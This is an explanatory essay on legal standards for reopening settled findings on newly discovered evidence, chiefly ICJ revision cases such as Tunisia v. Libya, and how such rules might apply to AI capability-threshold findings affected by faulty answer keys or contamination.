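# Reopening Settled Findings on Newly Discovered Evidence: Legal Standards and AI Threshold Findings

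## What it means to reopen a settled finding

Courts, government agencies and scientific journals settle questions of fact so that other people can act on the answers. A court rules that a border runs along a certain ridge, an agency determines that a gas endangers public health, or a journal publishes a result after its reviewers accept it. Each of these is a *finding*, an official determination of fact that has legal or practical consequences. Later evidence sometimes suggests that a finding was wrong, so most institutions have a rule for *reopening* it, or taking it up again after it has been settled. These rules differ widely in the evidence they admit and the time they allow. AI developers and the governments that regulate them now face the same problem, because they make findings that an AI model has reached a dangerous level of ability, and such a finding can halt work on the model.

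### Why findings become final

*Finality*, which lawyers also call res judicata ("a matter judged"), is the rule that a decided question stays decided once the ordinary routes of challenge have run out. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides disputes between states, gave two purposes for it in a genocide case that Bosnia and Herzegovina had brought against Serbia and Montenegro. According to the *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), legal relations are stable only if litigation ends at some point, and a party that has won an issue has an interest in not having to argue it again. In Allen v. McCurry (1980), the US Supreme Court reasoned more practically that finality spares people the cost and trouble of repeated lawsuits, saves the courts' time, and encourages reliance on decisions by preventing inconsistent ones.

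Reliance on a finding probably matters most outside the courtroom. People build houses on land that a judge awarded to them, and factories buy equipment to meet a standard. The longer a finding has stood, the more people have invested on the basis of it, and the more they lose if it is reversed.

The Bosnian case also shows a drawback of finality, although the point at issue was as much one of law as of fact. In 1996 the ICJ decided that it could hear the claim, which implied that the respondent state was entitled to appear before it. In 2004, in other cases, the court concluded that the same state had not been a member of the United Nations at the relevant time, which cast doubt on the premise of the 1996 decision. The respondent asked the court to reconsider, but it refused because the 1996 decision was final. That decision could be reopened only through *revision* (the reopening of a final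 judgment by the court that gave it, on a newly discovered fact), which the respondent had already tried without success. The court therefore kept to its earlier answer even though its own later reasoning had undercut it.

Sometimes a tribunal weighs the new evidence and reaches the opposite result. *In the Matter of Jamie W. Lowe* (2013) concerned whether Lowe owed the Army Corps of Engineers $2,334.74 in overpaid tax allowance. Lowe told the Civilian Board of Contract Appeals, a US tribunal that also hears federal employees' relocation claims, that the Corps had never paid him $3,423.45 in other benefits. The Corps did not respond to this, so the board ordered it to pay him the difference. The Corps produced the record of a $9,500 travel advance only after that order. Lowe still owed exactly $3,423.45 of the advance at the start of 2011, and the Corps had deducted that amount from his benefits.

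The board was displeased because its rules had obliged the Corps to hand over that record the first time. But it thought it could not ignore a document that showed its decision was wrong, and it quoted an older formula about doing justice "in light of all the facts". It reversed its decision, and Lowe owed $2,334.69. This reopening was easier than most because the sum was small, the decision was only months old, and the new record left nothing in dispute.

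### Four routes to undoing a finding

Suppose a county health office tests a private well, finds nitrate above the legal limit and orders the owner to stop selling the water. A year later the owner wants the order lifted, and might give any of four different reasons.

The official may have misread the laboratory sheet in the office's own file, which showed a reading below the limit. That is a matter for *appeal*, where a higher body asks whether the decision was wrong on the evidence the office had. Or the laboratory's calibration log may show that the instrument was reading a third too high that week. If the log existed when the office made its finding but nobody concerned knew of it, the error is a *newly discovered fact* and calls for reopening, or revision if the decider is a court. Or the reading may have been right, but the farm next door has since stopped spreading fertiliser and the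 water is now clean. This is a *later event*, which may make the finding out of date without showing that it was wrong, and the owner needs a review of present conditions. Finally, the county may have raised its nitrate limit, or its lawyers may have concluded that the office has no power over private wells. The office then withdraws the order on grounds of policy or law, even if nobody has learned anything new about the water.

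These distinctions are easy to blur, and people have reasons to blur them. An owner who missed the deadline for an appeal will be tempted to present an old argument as new evidence. An agency that has changed its mind may prefer to attribute the change to new science.

In ICC v. Locomotive Engineers (1987), the US Supreme Court treated new evidence and error differently as grounds for reopening a decision. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated American railways, could reopen its decisions for "material error, new evidence, or substantially changed circumstances". In October 1982 it allowed two railroads to run trains over another company's track. Nearly six months later a union asked it to declare that the railroads could not use their own crews there, and the commission refused. The justices held that the union could not challenge that refusal in court on a claim of error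 alone. If courts could not review refusals to reopen, someone with new facts would lose any chance to put them before a judge, through no fault of their own. Someone who complains of an error in the original record had sixty days to appeal, and hearing the complaint later would in effect abolish that deadline for serious enough mistakes. Four of the nine justices agreed with the result but thought the majority had invented the distinction.

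American civil procedure treats newly discovered evidence of old facts separately from later events. Rule 60 of the US Court of International Trade, which nearly matches the general federal rule as printed in OpenJurist's *28 USC Appendix Rule 60*, lists newly discovered evidence as one ground for relief from a final judgment. A separate ground covers a judgment that it is "no longer equitable" to apply in future. A party who relies on newly discovered evidence must move within a year of the judgment. A party who relies on changed conditions has no fixed deadline but must move within a reasonable time, which seems right, since nobody can predict when conditions will change.

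Anthropic has already made a withdrawal on policy grounds. Its safety policy once listed cyberattacks as a category for which it had yet to set a threshold. The February 2026 version dropped the category, although the company still tests for cyberattack ability (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). A company can make such a change without any evidence about any model.

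### Threshold findings and how they go wrong

A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, that triggers duties when a model reaches it. The major AI developers committed at Seoul in 2024 to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless "adequately mitigated". Anterola and colleagues cite a count by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, of twelve published company policies. Nine have capability thresholds, nine state conditions for halting a model's deployment, and eight state conditions for halting its development. Laws such as the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 increasingly require frameworks like these.

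A *threshold finding* is a finding that something being measured, here an AI model, has reached a level that triggers consequences. OpenAI announced one about its model Astra in *Path to Astra* (2026). A few weeks earlier, it had paused some work on the model because it could not "rule out" that the model had reached the level, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Tests are only part of the basis for such decisions, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), both companies and governments rely on them when they decide on releases.

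A *false positive* is a finding that a model reached a threshold when it had not. Suppose a developer has promised to halt work on any model that correctly answers at least 80 of 100 questions about handling dangerous viruses. A model scores 83, and the developer stops work. Three months later, a virologist finds twelve wrong entries in the answer key. On nine of those questions, the model had given the same wrong answer as the key and gained a point. On two, it had given the right answer and lost a point. On the last, it was wrong under both the original and corrected keys. The corrected score is 83 − 9 + 2 = 76, so the model never reached the threshold. The errors were already in the key on the day of the test, so they are a newly discovered fact in the strict sense.

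Faulty answer keys are common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists human error in labelling correct answers as a known cause of misleading scores. In June 2026 the research group Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) reports that the group corrected 135 problems and removed 12, a total of 42% of the test.

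It is odd that the model in the invented example makes the same mistakes as the key. Perhaps both drew on one mistaken textbook, or perhaps the key leaked into the model's training data. Without some such link, a faulty key mostly lowers a model's score. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern from physicists' checks of six physics tests. On three of the six, the physicists traced 148 of 152 apparent failures to a flawed question, key or grader. On the physics part of a test called Humanity's Last Exam, one model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the team fixed the grading and removed 86 of 202 questions. But on four of the tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, the physicists looked only at questions on which the grader had rejected every one of a model's attempts, so they could not have found wrong answers there that a bad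 key had marked correct. The audit is therefore good evidence that keys are often wrong, but it doesn't show much about how often they raise a model's score.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) documents a case of overstatement. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a person would need, at which the model succeeds half the time. Its statistical fit mistakenly included a penalty term that flattened the curve relating success to task length, which lengthened the estimated horizons of the strongest models. When METR removed the term in March 2026, recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%. If a rule had set a threshold at ten hours, a model with a published horizon of eleven hours could have dropped back below it. But METR's stated uncertainty was already often a factor of two in each direction, far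 larger than the error. It is not obvious that a correction should undo a finding when the correction is smaller than the uncertainty accepted when the finding was made.

Test questions can also leak into training data, which researchers call contamination. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) compared models' accuracy on original questions and on paraphrases of them. For models that other researchers had deliberately trained on the test, the advantage on the original questions was about 19 percentage points larger than for a clean model. Yet across 47 public models, the ranking hardly changed when paraphrases replaced the originals. A stable ranking helps in choosing between models, but it doesn't show that a threshold finding is sound, because that finding compares one score with a fixed line. OpenAI was worried about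 contamination with Astra and built a second test from more recently disclosed software flaws.

A rule on reopening can be too strict or too lax, and both errors matter equally. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in the thresholds that trigger outside audits, between burdening a harmless developer and leaving a dangerous one unexamined, and notes that people differ over which they would rather tolerate. If a reopening rule is too strict, a harmless model stays halted because of a typing error. If it is too lax, a developer with enough money and patience can keep searching a test for flaws until it gets a true finding overturned.

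### Six questions to put to any rule

The rules of courts, agencies, journals and AI regulators use different vocabularies, but one can compare them by asking the same things of each.

1. What counts as new? Most rules accept a newly discovered fact, and many exclude later events or send them down another route. A *retest*, meaning a new evaluation of the same AI model after a threshold finding, fits neither category comfortably. Its result did not exist when the developer made the finding, but the ability it measures did.

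2. Should the applicant have found it sooner? The *diligence test* is the requirement that the applicant could not reasonably have found the evidence earlier. The US Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in an opinion on FindLaw, applied it to a litigant named Bumphus: evidence is "new" only if reasonable diligence would not have turned it up before judgment. The Army Corps would have failed this test, since the record of the advance concerned its own payment. A developer that wrote its own faulty answer key might fail it too.

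3. How much must the evidence matter? The *decisiveness test* requires that it would have changed the result, or, in a milder version, that it would probably have done so. The CBCA used the milder version in Lowe's case. In the virus example a fall from 83 to 76 passes either version, while a fall from 83 to 81 passes neither.

4. By when, and how often, may one ask? A *discovery clock* is a time limit that runs from the day the new evidence came to light. An *outer limit* runs from the day of the original decision, whatever anyone finds later; the one-year limit in Rule 60 is of this kind, and the ICJ's rule on revision, Article 61 of its Statute, has both. A *waiting period* works the other way round. It is a time after the decision during which the decider accepts no request at all, and it keeps a determined applicant from asking every week.

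5. Who may ask, and who decides? In revision the parties ask, and the court that gave the judgment decides. The Interstate Commerce Commission could also reopen a matter on its own initiative. With an AI company's own threshold the applicant and the decider may be the same firm, which also bears the cost of the halt and so has a strong motive to look for mistakes in one direction only.

6. What is the *interim effect*, that is, does the finding stay in force while the request is pending? Under Rule 60 the judgment does. For a halted AI model the choice is harsher than usual. If the halt continues, a developer may lose months over a model that never reached the threshold. If it lapses and the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, no later decision can call back the copies.

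## Tunisia v. Libya: the ICJ's rule on revision

In July 1984 Tunisia asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to revise its judgment about the seabed between Tunisia and Libya. This was the first such request to the ICJ or its predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, although a rule on revision had existed since the early 1920s. In *Application for Revision and Interpretation of the Judgment of 24 February 1982* (1985), all fourteen judges rejected the request. They held that Tunisia should have found its evidence earlier and that the evidence would not have changed the result. The first holding is harder to assess, because the evidence was a set of coordinates that Libya had held all along and had described to the court only loosely.

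### Article 61, paragraph by paragraph

Under the first paragraph of Article 61 of the Statute, the treaty that governs the court, a state may ask for revision only if it has discovered a fact "of such a nature as to be a decisive factor". Neither the court nor the requesting state may have known the fact when the court gave its judgment, and the state's ignorance must not be "due to negligence". The rule therefore includes both a decisiveness test and a diligence test. It doesn't matter whether the other state knew the fact, so Libya's knowledge of its own coordinates did not count against Tunisia.

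The wording causes a small problem when a state finds evidence after the hearings have closed but before the court delivers its judgment, too late to submit it. Read literally, the paragraph excludes that evidence for good, since the state knew of it "when the judgment was given". Mujuzi (2025), in *The International Court of Justice's Jurisdiction to Review Its Judgments*, argues that the court should accept a request for revision in this situation.

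The second paragraph splits the procedure into two stages. The court first decides only whether the request is admissible. If it is, the court reopens the case with a judgment that records the new fact and recognises that it is serious enough to justify doing so. Only then do the two states argue about what the original judgment should have been. An applicant has to succeed at both stages, and Tunisia failed at the first.

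It is unclear what the second stage would involve. Bastid (1985), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bastid*, pointed out that the Statute does not specify whether the court would then review the whole case or only part of it. Tunisia had appointed Suzanne Bastid as a judge for the case, as a state may do when no judge of its nationality is on the bench. She concluded that the court must be strict at the first stage, because otherwise a state could use a request for revision to argue the merits again. The court has still not reached the second stage in any case. It refused two more requests in 2003, and another was withdrawn in 2018.

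The third paragraph of Article 61 allows the court to require the applicant to comply with the judgment before it reopens the case. A state that has lost an island might have to hand it over before the judges will consider evidence that the island was its own. The article does not suspend a judgment while a request for revision is pending, so the finding stands in the meantime.

The last two paragraphs set the time limits. A state must apply within six months of discovering the fact and no later than ten years after the judgment. Mujuzi calculates that a state that discovers a fact nine years and five months after the judgment has the full six months to apply, but one that discovers it after nine years and ten months has only two.

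In its later case law, the court has counted five conditions for revision. The request must rest on the discovery of a fact, the fact must be decisive, the court and the applicant must not have known of it, the applicant must not have been at fault for not knowing, and the request must be made in time. Because a request must meet all five, the judges can stop at the first that fails. Mujuzi thinks they should check the time limits first and dismiss a late request without discussing anything else, but in practice they have started with the nature of the fact.

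Only a party to the case may request revision, so the court cannot revise a judgment on its own initiative, even if a judge discovers a decisive document.

### Five years, ten years or no limit

States drafted the rule in 1920 and 1921, when the League of Nations was setting up the Permanent Court. Mujuzi has traced the debate through the League's records. The first proposals had no deadline and a fairly low bar. Denmark would have allowed revision on a new fact that "may have influenced the decision", and an early draft of the whole scheme required only a fact or document of a kind to influence it. The next version required a "decisive factor", added the condition about negligence and barred any request after five years. Mujuzi found no explanation for the move from "influence" to "decisive", though that change probably does more than any other to make revision hard to get.

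The delegates argued about the five-year limit. Italy wanted ten years, while Argentina and Switzerland wanted no limit, so that a state could come back whenever its evidence turned up. The Greek delegate accepted that it might be unjust to leave a mistaken award in place, but argued that it could be "still more unjust" to reverse the situation that had resulted from it. After a certain time, he said, the parties' position had to be settled for good.

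Canada's delegate, looking for a compromise, first proposed a shorter period running from the discovery, then a long fixed period combined with a very short one running from the discovery. The French delegate suggested ten years for the fixed period and six months for the other. The delegates unanimously rejected the proposal to have no limit. They adopted the ten-year limit by seven votes to three and the six-month limit by only five to four, with the chairman abstaining.

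The four had a reasonable complaint. Italy's delegate called discovery "a very indefinite point of departure". Brazil's agreed that it was too vague, and added that a six-month rule would nullify the ten-year period. That slightly overstates the problem, since the ten-year period still helps a state that finds its evidence late, though not one that finds it early. The French delegate answered that an applicant has every interest in asking quickly, and the Italian replied that there was then no reason for the limit. Neither mentioned the other party, which the six-month limit presumably protects from an opponent that withholds good evidence until a convenient moment.

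Suppose an archivist in a foreign ministry finds an old map in January, a historian realises in May what it shows, and a surveyor confirms it in September. A request for revision filed the following February meets the six-month limit only if the discovery happened in September. Mujuzi reads the drafting history to mean that the clock starts when the state discovers the fact, even if it gets the document later. That reading covers documents that arrive late, but it does not settle which of the three dates counts as the discovery.

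Tunisia's request could have tested the point. According to Bastid, Tunisia may have learned of most of the coordinates only when it received the report of an expert it had appointed. If so, Tunisia had some control over the date of its discovery, because it chose when to hire him. Libya argued that the request was too late, but the court had already found against Tunisia on negligence and did not rule on the timing.

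When states drew up the ICJ's Statute in 1945, they copied the article almost word for word. The main change was that "sentence" became "judgment", after the British delegate observed that "sentence" meant a punishment.

### The 1982 boundary

Tunisia and Libya were in dispute over the continental shelf, the seabed beyond a state's territorial sea, where the coastal state has the right to the oil and gas. In 1977 they agreed to ask the ICJ which legal principles applied and how to apply them in practice, so that their own experts could draw the boundary.

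The court ruled on 24 February 1982. In the sector nearer the coast, the boundary was to follow a straight line drawn from Ras Ajdir, where the land frontier meets the sea, through an offshore point at 33°55′ N, 12° E. The line ran at approximately 26 degrees east of north, with Tunisia's shelf to the west and Libya's to the east.

Oil concessions were among the court's reasons for choosing that line. In 1966 Tunisia had granted an exploration permit whose eastern edge ran out to sea in steps, with corners roughly along a line at 26 degrees. Two years later Libya granted Concession No. 137 on the other side. The court took the two edges to follow much the same line, which both states had respected for some years. It thought this "highly relevant" to the method of drawing the boundary because it indicated what the two states had considered fair. It also stated that their claims did not overlap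 until 1974, and then only some fifty miles from the coast.

The court relied on Libya for the position of Concession No. 137. Libya had said in its first written pleading that the concession lay east of a line running south-southwest from the open-water point "to a point about one nautical mile offshore", and that the open-water point was at an angle of 26 degrees as viewed from Ras Ajdir. Most readers would picture a line running at 26 degrees all the way from the open-water point to a spot just off Ras Ajdir.

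### What the coordinates showed

The edge of the concession ran at about 25 degrees, not 26. Its southern end was at 33°10′ N, 11°35′ E, about a mile east of Ras Ajdir. The open-water point is 45 nautical miles north and about 21 nautical miles east of that end, and the angle whose tangent is 21/45 is about 25 degrees. Tunisia's expert, working more exactly, got 24°57′. Measured from Ras Ajdir itself, a mile further west, the fraction is 22/45 and the angle is 26 degrees. Nothing Libya had told the court about the concession was strictly false, because the open-water point does lie at 26 degrees from Ras Ajdir and the southern end of the concession does lie about a mile from Ras Ajdir.

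The expert also found that the corners of Tunisia's permit did not lie on one straight line. A line that kept all of them to its west would have to run at 27°50′. Lines drawn from Ras Ajdir at 26 degrees and at 27°50′ are about a mile and a half apart after fifty miles. Tunisia argued that the court's boundary therefore gave Libya seabed inside the Tunisian permit, although the "entire decision" had rested on the two edges matching. If the court would not revise the judgment, Tunisia asked it to interpret the judgment in Tunisia's favour, or to correct the open-water point as an error and use the easternmost corner of the permit instead.

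Tunisia had named as its new fact a resolution that Libya's Council of Ministers passed in March 1968. Libya first objected that the coordinates were not in the resolution but in an annex to the concession agreement. The court called this objection over-formalistic and treated the coordinates themselves as the fact, regardless of which document contained them.

But the Court did not treat the overlap as new. Tunisia knew where its own permit was, and anyone who had drawn a line at 26 degrees on the same chart would have seen the corners of the permit crossing it. The overlap measured from the 26-degree line was almost twice as large as the overlap measured from the concession's actual edge, which started further east. The coordinates Tunisia had discovered therefore weakened its complaint of encroachment, because they showed that Libya had encroached less than the description of the concession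 implied.

The court also ruled that judges must be taken to know every fact established by the material before them, whether or not they mention it, and that a party cannot plead ignorance of anything in its opponent's pleadings. The rule mattered because the exact edge of Tunisia's permit had been in the file all along. Oda (1985), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Oda*, explained that Tunisia had supplied it only as a list of survey reference numbers, and that the court had never worked out the coordinates or asked for them. A mistake about the permit was therefore a mistake on the record, which an appeal court could have corrected, but ICJ judgments cannot be appealed. The court can correct a slip in a judgment, such as a misprint, but it regarded Tunisia's alleged error as one of substance.

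### Why the court found negligence

Neither state had given the International Court of Justice the exact coordinates of Concession No. 137, so the court asked whether Tunisia could have got them elsewhere and whether it had been in Tunisia's interest to do so. If both were true, Tunisia could not claim that the fact had been "unknown" to it, even if no Tunisian official had ever seen the figures. The court had reasoned similarly in a 1951 fisheries case, when it held that the United Kingdom, as a maritime power with interests in the North Sea, "could not have been ignorant" of a Norwegian decree of 1869.

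There was plenty of evidence that Tunisia could have found the coordinates. Libya published the 1968 resolution in its official gazette. A few months later, the trade publication *Middle East Economic Survey* carried it with a note that the acreage was near the Tunisian border. The coordinates never appeared in print, but Libya's petroleum regulations gave the public access to a register and to maps of all current concessions. Libya said the figures were "readily obtainable in Tripoli".

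An independent firm of petroleum consultants had obtained the coordinates in 1976, six years before the judgment, so Libya's claim that they were available did not rest on its word alone. This seems to have settled the matter. Tunisia did not explain why it could not have obtained the coordinates too, either itself or from the firm. As Mujuzi reads the judgment, Libya in effect had to show first that the information was within reach, and Tunisia then had to show why it had not been able to get it.

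Tunisia answered that its representatives had been asking the Libyans for the text without success since 1968, which Libya denied. The judges did not decide who was right, because they could rely on diplomatic notes between the two governments. In those notes, Libya had told Tunisia that the maps were published and available to everyone, and Tunisia had replied that it would be "simpler" for Libya to send them. The judges accepted that asking the other government was correct diplomatic practice, but said Tunisia should have tried other lawful means when that failed.

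Tunisia's own complaint to Libya showed that it had reason to look for the boundaries of Concession No. 137. In April 1976 it told Libya that it had contested the concession since 1968 because the concession extended into the Tunisian shelf. A state that makes this complaint would be expected to know or try to find out where the concession ends. The judges also expected a state to learn the coordinates of its neighbour's concessions before sending a delegation to negotiate a boundary. And if one party to a lawsuit describes a concession vaguely, they said, the other should find the details instead of merely commenting on the description.

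### Why the coordinates were not decisive

The negligence finding was enough to reject Tunisia's request for revision. The judges also considered whether the new fact was decisive because Tunisia's fallback request, for an interpretation of the 1982 judgment, depended on the same question of which parts of the reasoning had mattered.

The court began with the wording of its 1982 decision. Tunisia read the decision as requiring the line to pass through the two points, follow the angle, and match the concessions. The court replied that only the two points defined the line, and that the angle and the concessions were explanatory. That reply alone did not settle the request for revision, since a court may choose two points because of a mistaken belief. The judges acknowledged this and asked whether they would have decided differently if they had known the coordinates.

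The judges thought the concessions had not been decisive. They had also considered the shape of the coasts, the position of some islands, the land frontier and the length of each state's coastline. The 26-degree line corresponded to the perpendicular to the coast at the frontier, which had served as an informal maritime limit for over sixty years, for sponge fishing among other things. Without the concessions, there would still have been a case for the same line.

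The court also could not have meant that the two edges matched exactly when it wrote that one was "aligned" on the other, because one edge was straight and the other was a staircase, so there were bound to be triangular gaps or overlaps between them. Both states had told the judges in the original case that the staircase ran at about 26 degrees, and Tunisia had used that figure in its written reply.

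Most importantly, the concessions had counted as evidence of what each state thought was fair. Tunisia chose its edge in 1966, when Libya had no concession in the area. Libya then chose the open-water point as a corner of No. 137, and that point is at 26 degrees from Ras Ajdir wherever the other end of the edge lies. Libya kept to 26 degrees for two later concessions further out. The court had expressly said in 1982 that it was not relying on estoppel, the principle that a state cannot go back on a position it has led another state to rely on. Tunisia would have had a better argument if the judgment had rested on estoppel, because the judges might then have had to ask whether Libya had really recognised the Tunisian edge, and even a slight overlap could have mattered.

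The judges conceded that if they had known the coordinates, they might have worded the 1982 judgment differently and been more precise about the overlap, but Article 61 requires more than that for revision. They agreed to interpret the judgment at Tunisia's request, but said only that the line runs through the two points.

A decisiveness test is hard to pass when the original finding came from weighing many factors together, because the decider can always answer that the other factors would have been enough. The developer in the invented virus test can prove its point by removing one factor and showing that the finding no longer holds, but Tunisia had no single factor it could remove in this way.

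The test also leaves a court to judge how much its own mistake mattered. In 1982 the ICJ singled out the concessions as a circumstance to which the two states had given "insufficient weight". In 1985 it stressed how many other circumstances there had been. The two statements are compatible, but it is understandable that Tunisia took the first one seriously.

Two of the judges who voted against Tunisia thought that the court should have been franker. Schwebel (1985), in *Separate Opinion of Judge Schwebel*, wrote that if the court had known in 1982 of an overlap close to the coast before 1974, the terms of its judgment were "inexplicable". He thought Tunisia had proved the court wrong on this point. He still agreed that such a minor overlap would not have changed the boundary, and his agreement carries more weight because he did not try to explain the error away.

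Oda had dissented in 1982 and had never thought the line was adequately justified. In 1985 he asked why the court had picked a point on the edge of the Libyan concession rather than one on the edge of the Tunisian permit. He answered Tunisia that any case for changing the judgment lay in its poor reasoning. The new coordinates did not affect that reasoning, and the Statute does not allow revision for poor reasoning.

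### Trusting the other side's description

Article 61 requires the applicant to have been diligent but sets no condition on the other side's candour, so it did not help Tunisia that it had believed Libya. Libya had the coordinates and could have supplied them on a single sheet of paper, but it gave a description that was easy to misread. It had also given the court a map on which all the corners of the Tunisian permit appeared to lie on the 26-degree line. Tunisia's expert said this was incorrect, though another of Libya's maps did show some overlap. A state that describes its own records vaguely runs no risk under this rule, and it keeps a favourable judgment if its opponent fails to check.

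Oda also observed, in Tunisia's favour, that the pleadings suggested neither state had expected the edges of the concessions to be relevant. The court had made them important on its own initiative, without verifying where they were. Oda thought that "solely the Court" was at fault for this omission. If he was right, it is a little unfair to expect Tunisia to have researched their location in advance.

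The record doesn't show much trust, however. By its own account, Tunisia had contested this concession since 1968 and had repeatedly asked for the details. Even without foreseeing the court's reasoning, it had reason to want to know how far the concession reached into what it regarded as its own seabed. Libya's description was also visibly incomplete. "About one nautical mile offshore" does not give an exact position, and a careful reader would have noticed that one end of the line was missing. As Oda accepted, there was no evidence that Libya had deliberately concealed anything. The finding of negligence seems fair on these facts.

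Faulting Tunisia for not checking would be much less fair if Libya had supplied exact coordinates that were wrong. A party that relies on a precise figure from the only government in a position to know it has a far better excuse than one that doesn't follow up on a vague description. The court's remarks concerned a concession that one party had described "without precision", so they don't settle what happens when the description is precise and false.

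The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, which Mujuzi compares with Article 61, has separate grounds of revision for new evidence and for the discovery that decisive evidence was false, forged or falsified. The first ground requires that the applicant was not responsible for the evidence's absence from the trial, but the second has no such condition. Mujuzi thinks that Article 61 covers both situations. If so, its negligence condition would apply to both, and a state deceived by a forgery would have to show that it could not reasonably have detected it.

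Bastid thought that the court could have dismissed the request because there was no new fact, without addressing which party should have informed the other. The 1982 judgment already quoted Libya's description, with the open-water point, the direction of the line and the mile offshore. The new document added only the coordinates of the near end. Her approach would have led to the same result with less comment on Tunisia's conduct, but it would also have given future applicants less guidance.

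The ICJ was much stricter with Tunisia than the board in Jamie Lowe's case was with the Army Corps of Engineers, which had held the missing record itself. One can defend the difference on the ground that people rely on international boundaries. But Tunisia applied for revision after only 29 months, and in 1985 the two states still had not drawn the boundary or made any progress towards the treaty they had promised. The Greek delegate's worry about upsetting a settled situation hardly applied to them. Article 61 sets the same conditions throughout its ten-year limit, however recent the judgment and however little anyone has relied on it.

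## Later applications to the ICJ: later events, new science and old archives

Tunisia failed because it could have found its evidence sooner and because the evidence changed little. Later applicants had difficulty with other parts of Article 61. Yugoslavia relied on something that happened after the judgment, El Salvador on new science about an old event, and Malaysia on papers from a British archive. The ICJ rejected the requests of Yugoslavia and El Salvador in 2003, and Malaysia dropped its own in 2018, two weeks before the hearings.

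### Yugoslavia: an event after the judgment

In March 1993 Bosnia and Herzegovina sued the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, the state that Serbia and Montenegro had formed, for breaches of the Genocide Convention. The court could hear the case under that treaty only if Yugoslavia was a party, and in July 1996 the judges ruled that it was. In April 1992 the new state had declared that it continued the socialist Yugoslavia and would keep all its commitments, and nobody had disputed that it was bound by the convention.

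Its position in the United Nations was much less clear. In September 1992 the General Assembly decided that the new state could not automatically take over the old one's membership, should apply for its own, and could not take part in the Assembly's work. The UN's chief lawyer advised that the decision neither ended nor suspended "Yugoslavia's" membership. The old flag and nameplate stayed in place at the UN, which went on charging the new state dues, set at 0.11% of the regular budget for 1995.

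This lasted until a new president, Vojislav Koštunica, asked for admission on 27 October 2000. The General Assembly admitted Yugoslavia as a new member five days later. Yugoslavia then joined the Genocide Convention again, with a reservation to the article the court had relied on. In April 2001 it applied for revision of the 1996 judgment.

In its written application, Yugoslavia named the admission as the new fact. By the hearings in November 2002, its lawyers were arguing instead that the admission had only "revealed" two facts that were already true in 1996: Yugoslavia had not been a party to the court's Statute, and it had not inherited the old state's obligations under the convention. They reasoned that an organisation does not admit a state that is already a member, so the admission in 2000 proved that Yugoslavia had not been a member in 1996.

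The argument was not a silly one, because evidence often comes into existence long after the thing it proves. Geiß, in *Revision Proceedings before the International Court of Justice*, gives the example of Ferrandi, a case in which the European Court of Justice treated medical reports written after its judgment as relevant facts. The reports described the applicant's health at the time of the judgment. (The request still failed, because it was late.)

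The judges rejected Yugoslavia's request by ten votes to three. According to the International Court of Justice's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 July 1996* (2003), a "new" fact under Article 61 is one that existed when the court gave its judgment and was discovered afterwards. A later event does not qualify, whatever its legal consequences, so Yugoslavia's admission to the UN did not count. The judges held that the two facts the admission had supposedly revealed were really legal consequences that Yugoslavia was drawing from later events, and that such consequences are not facts. They added that the admission could not retroactively change Yugoslavia's peculiar position between 1992 and 2000, which everyone had known about in 1996. The only unknowns then were whether and when Yugoslavia would apply to the UN, and whether the UN would accept it.

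This last point seems to me the strongest. Anyone who knew every event up to July 1996 already had all the facts needed to decide whether Yugoslavia was a member. Only the legal effect of those events remained open. An undiscovered map is different, because it would have given the judges a fact they did not know.

Geiß, who had worked on Yugoslavia's legal team, complained that the court never explained in its judgment why non-membership in 1996 was a "consequence" and not a fact. Judge Vereshchetin, who dissented, thought it natural to call a state's status in an organisation a fact. Geiß also pointed out that rulings on whether a court may hear a case usually depend on this kind of legal status, so a narrow reading of "fact" makes them almost impossible to revise. The complaint gained some weight in 2004, when the court concluded in the other cases mentioned earlier that this same state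 had not been a UN member, which is close to what Yugoslavia had been trying to establish a year before.

But Geiß accepted that later events must stay outside Article 61. His example was an island that disappears after the court has awarded it to one of the parties. He also argued from the diligence test, which presupposes that the applicant could have known the fact at the time, since a state cannot be negligent in overlooking something that has not happened yet.

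### El Salvador: a second reason for the same result

El Salvador's evidence did concern the past. In 1992 a chamber (a smaller panel) of the court had settled six stretches of El Salvador's land frontier with Honduras. The starting point was that former Spanish colonies keep the provincial boundaries they had at independence, in this case in 1821. Near the Gulf of Fonseca that boundary was the river Goascorán. Honduras claimed the river's present course. El Salvador answered that the river had once reached the gulf at another inlet and had then abruptly shifted to its present bed. It argued that after such a shift, which lawyers call *avulsion*, the boundary stays in the old bed.

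The 1992 chamber found no record of a sudden change of course and no scientific evidence that the river had ever reached the inlet in question. It also said that any claim to a bed abandoned before 1821 "must be rejected", because it was new and did not fit the history of the dispute. Delegates of the two states had agreed in 1880 to recognise the river as the frontier, and El Salvador had first mentioned an abandoned bed in 1972.

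El Salvador applied for revision on 10 September 2002, one day before the ten-year outer limit expired. Honduras called the timing procedural bad faith. The application relied on an August 2002 report on the geology, hydrology and history of the delta, and on a field study that year for traces of the old bed. El Salvador now believed that the river had abruptly changed course in the eighteenth century, probably in a cyclone in 1762, and not in the seventeenth century, as it had suggested in the original case. It said that nobody could have done this work before the 1992 judgment, given the state of the science and the civil war that had lasted for most of the preceding twelve years.

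A newly formed chamber of five judges rejected the request by four votes to one without ruling on the science or the excuses. The International Court of Justice's *Application for Revision of the Judgment of 11 September 1992* (2003) starts from the decisiveness test. The judges assumed that the alleged facts were new and asked only whether they would have affected the decision. They held that the 1992 chamber had rejected El Salvador's claim because of that state's own conduct in the nineteenth century, so that it "does not matter" whether the river had jumped. (The same principle, that a state's behaviour can alter an inherited boundary, had helped El Salvador in another sector, where Honduras had acquiesced in its claim from 1881 to 1972.)

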